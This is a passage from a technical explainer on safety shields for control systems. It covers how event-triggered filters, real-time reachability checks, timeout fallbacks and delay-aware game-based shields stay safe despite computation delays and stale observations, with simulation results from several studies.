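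Second, the new action must respect the limit in the state where it takes effect, although the filter computed it for an earlier state. If its residual rises by at most c₂ per second, it rises by at most c₂T during the wait. The filter therefore looks for an action with r ≤ −δ, where δ is greater than (c₁ + c₂)T. When the new action takes over, its residual is still below −c₁T, which leaves enough time for the next computation, and the same argument applies to the action that follows.

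The trigger imitates a simple model of a neuron that accumulates charge, leaks some of it and fires at a threshold. One such accumulator starts charging when the old action's residual nears −c₁T, and its threshold is low enough that it fires by the time the residual reaches that value. A second accumulator charges when the action in force differs too much from the main controller's current output. Its purpose is to keep the machine from following an outdated command, which is unrelated to safety.

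Ogri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft approaching a target for 120 seconds, with T = 0.05 seconds. A filter that started a computation every T seconds solved 2,401 optimization problems. The event-triggered filter solved 142, only four of them for safety. Both filters used the extra margin δ and stayed within the limit throughout. A periodic filter without the margin violated the limit, which shows that the delay matters, but the spacecraft stayed in the safe set in that run too. Ogri and colleagues caution that the 94 percent reduction depends on this trajectory and on how they tuned the trigger.

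The margin also limits how long the computation can take. In this simulation, the largest δ that the thrusters could always satisfy was 0.01626, and c₁ and c₂ were both about 0.134, so the requirement δ > (c₁ + c₂)T can't be met if T exceeds about 61 milliseconds. The proof covers linear systems with an exactly known state and a known upper limit on computation time.

### Getting a sound answer by the deadline

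Another approach is to choose a computation that can stop early and still give a valid answer. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, did this for model cars one-tenth the size of real ones. At every control step, the shield works out where the car could go over the next second if it held the main controller's action:

1. Divide the second into ten steps and compute boxes that together contain every state the car could reach.
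2. Check whether any box touches an obstacle, the edge of the track or the predicted positions of another car.
3. Estimate how long it would take to repeat the computation with steps half as long, which means about twice the work. Repeat it if there is time; otherwise, return the latest result.

Every complete pass gives boxes large enough to contain every possible trajectory, so stopping after the first pass can cause a needless override but not a missed collision. Later passes tighten the boxes and may show that an apparent collision came only from coarse steps. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the same halving procedure for groups of machines and states a lemma that the computed set contains all possible trajectories over the horizon.

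An incomplete pass proves nothing, so the shield has to finish any pass it starts. If the estimate in step 3 is too low, the pass overruns. Musau and colleagues accepted occasional overruns in exchange for tighter boxes, and they ran the software on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee timing. They recorded 30 one-minute runs for each setting on the model car's onboard computer:

| Speed (m/s) | Time allowed (ms) | Average time (ms) | Longest time per run, averaged (ms) | Deadlines missed |
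|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.07 | 10.87 | 0.58% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10.41 | 24.42 | 0.00% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5.56 | 14.36 | 1.61% |
| 1.0 | 25 | 9.36 | 31.60 | 0.03% |

The car made 20 decisions per second, so 0.03 percent means roughly one missed deadline every three minutes. Most of these overruns probably did no harm, because the 25 milliseconds allowed were only half the control period. But the longest times varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 milliseconds in the last row, so some decisions may have taken more than the full period. A laptop that ran the simulations missed up to 2.83 percent of its 25-millisecond deadlines.

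The cars sometimes crashed even when the test finished on time. The test shows that holding one action for a second would be safe, but not that the backup program could recover from the next state, so the inductive safety argument for the other shields doesn't apply. Musau and colleagues also chose not to verify their backup program, a cautious version of a controller that steers toward the largest gap. In simulation, the shield prevented all collisions when the main controller followed a fixed path. With a neural network steering from camera images, the car still crashed in four of five runs in one setting. With the original gap-following controller, the car had no collisions in five runs in one setting without the shield, but crashed in every run with it. In later experiments, looking further ahead eliminated the collisions, but the backup program was then in control much more of the time.

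### What to do when no answer arrives

A shield that runs out of time to check a command can reject it and hand control to the backup program. Jäger and colleagues describe designs in which a timeout triggers a stored sequence of commands that an earlier check found safe.

This default is safe only if it takes effect in a recoverable state. In the original induction, a rejection is safe because the backup program acts from s_t, which is recoverable. If the shield waits until the end of the period for an answer, the backup program acts from s_{t+1} instead, so the previous decision has to guarantee that s_{t+1} is recoverable too.

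At 11.5 meters and 10 m/s, the car has 1.5 meters to spare. If it keeps accelerating at 3 m/s² while the shield waits, it uses up that margin in about 92 milliseconds. The car can still stop in time with a timeout after 50 milliseconds, but with a timeout at the end of the 100-millisecond period it overshoots by 12 centimeters, as before. In both cases the car was recoverable when the computation began, and the shield falls back to a verified program.

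One way to close the gap is for the shield to check each accepted action for the whole time it might stay in force, including the longest wait for the next decision. The other is for the machine to execute the backup program's action during the test and switch to the network's action only after the test passes. The second option needs no extra margin but gives the network less time in control. Either way, the timer must run independently of the test, or a test that never finishes could keep the timeout from triggering.

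The safe default after a timeout also depends on the acceptance rule. Under gatekeeper, braking immediately could stop the car on the railway crossing, so the safe default is to follow the rest of the stored plan. Under model predictive shielding, braking immediately is safe as long as it takes effect at the state that the last simulation checked.

### Acting on an old observation

An old observation is as good as a new one if the shield can calculate exactly what has happened since. Suppose the car's measured state is five control periods old and the shield has stored the five actions executed since then. The shield can replay those actions in the model, and if the model is exact, the result is the car's current state.

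The shield has to leave extra distance to cover whatever the replay can't predict. If the real acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s², then after half a second the car may be moving 0.25 m/s faster and be 6 centimeters farther along than the replay predicts. If the predicted speed is 10 m/s and the invariant is v² ≤ 9d, the shield has to leave about 63 centimeters more in front of the wall.

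Other road users are harder to predict, because the shield has no record of their actions. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, design shields for this case that work when the worst-case delay is known to be δ steps. The designer solves a game in advance between the protected car and its environment, in which the environment always makes the most dangerous move. The solution lists, for every state, all the actions after which the car can still avoid an accident forever. The shield uses this list rather than a separate backup program.

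With a delay of δ steps, the shield has only the state from δ steps ago and the actions the car has taken since. Many current states may be consistent with this information, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of them.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with δ, so the designer solves the game for a delay of zero first, then one, then two, and so on. If the car can't stay safe from some state with a delay of two steps, it can't with three either, so the algorithm can discard that state before solving for the longer delay. In one driving scenario, the computation took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 9, 34 and 119 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps.

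When the shield rejects an action, it must choose a replacement from the safe actions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two ways of scoring the states an action could lead to. *Controllability* is the longest delay with which the car could stay safe from that state, and *robustness* is the smallest number of steps from that state to an accident. The shield picks the action with the best average score over the states it could lead to. The two scores can differ greatly. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, constructs games in which a player can stay safe from some state under arbitrarily long delays, even though an accident is only a fixed number of steps away. In the 2023 experiments, however, robustness led to almost the same rate of overrides as controllability and took less computation.

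Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with a driving program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield received the other car's state up to three half-second steps late. In the other, pedestrians approached a crosswalk. The shields prevented every collision between cars and every violation of the pedestrian rule.

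The delays made the shields override the controller for longer. Without a delay, the car at the intersection braked once, continuously, until it was out of danger. With a delay, it braked earlier, and the shield switched on and off several times during a run. The shield braked for the worst move the other car could have made, then released the brakes when newer data showed that the other car had done something less dangerous. So old observations can cause both conservatism and chattering, even with a perfect model of the protected car.

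The safe runs are stronger evidence that the method works than that its guarantee holds. To model the cars' continuous motion as a finite game, Cano Córdoba and colleagues rounded positions to 2 meters and speeds to 1 m/s, and they assumed stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulated cars had. Even so, the car in the pedestrian scenario occasionally reached states in which no action counted as safe, which they attribute to discretization errors. The guarantee also does not hold if data arrives more than δ steps late. A larger δ protects against longer delays, but it leaves fewer states from which the car can certainly stay safe, so the shield has to intervene earlier.
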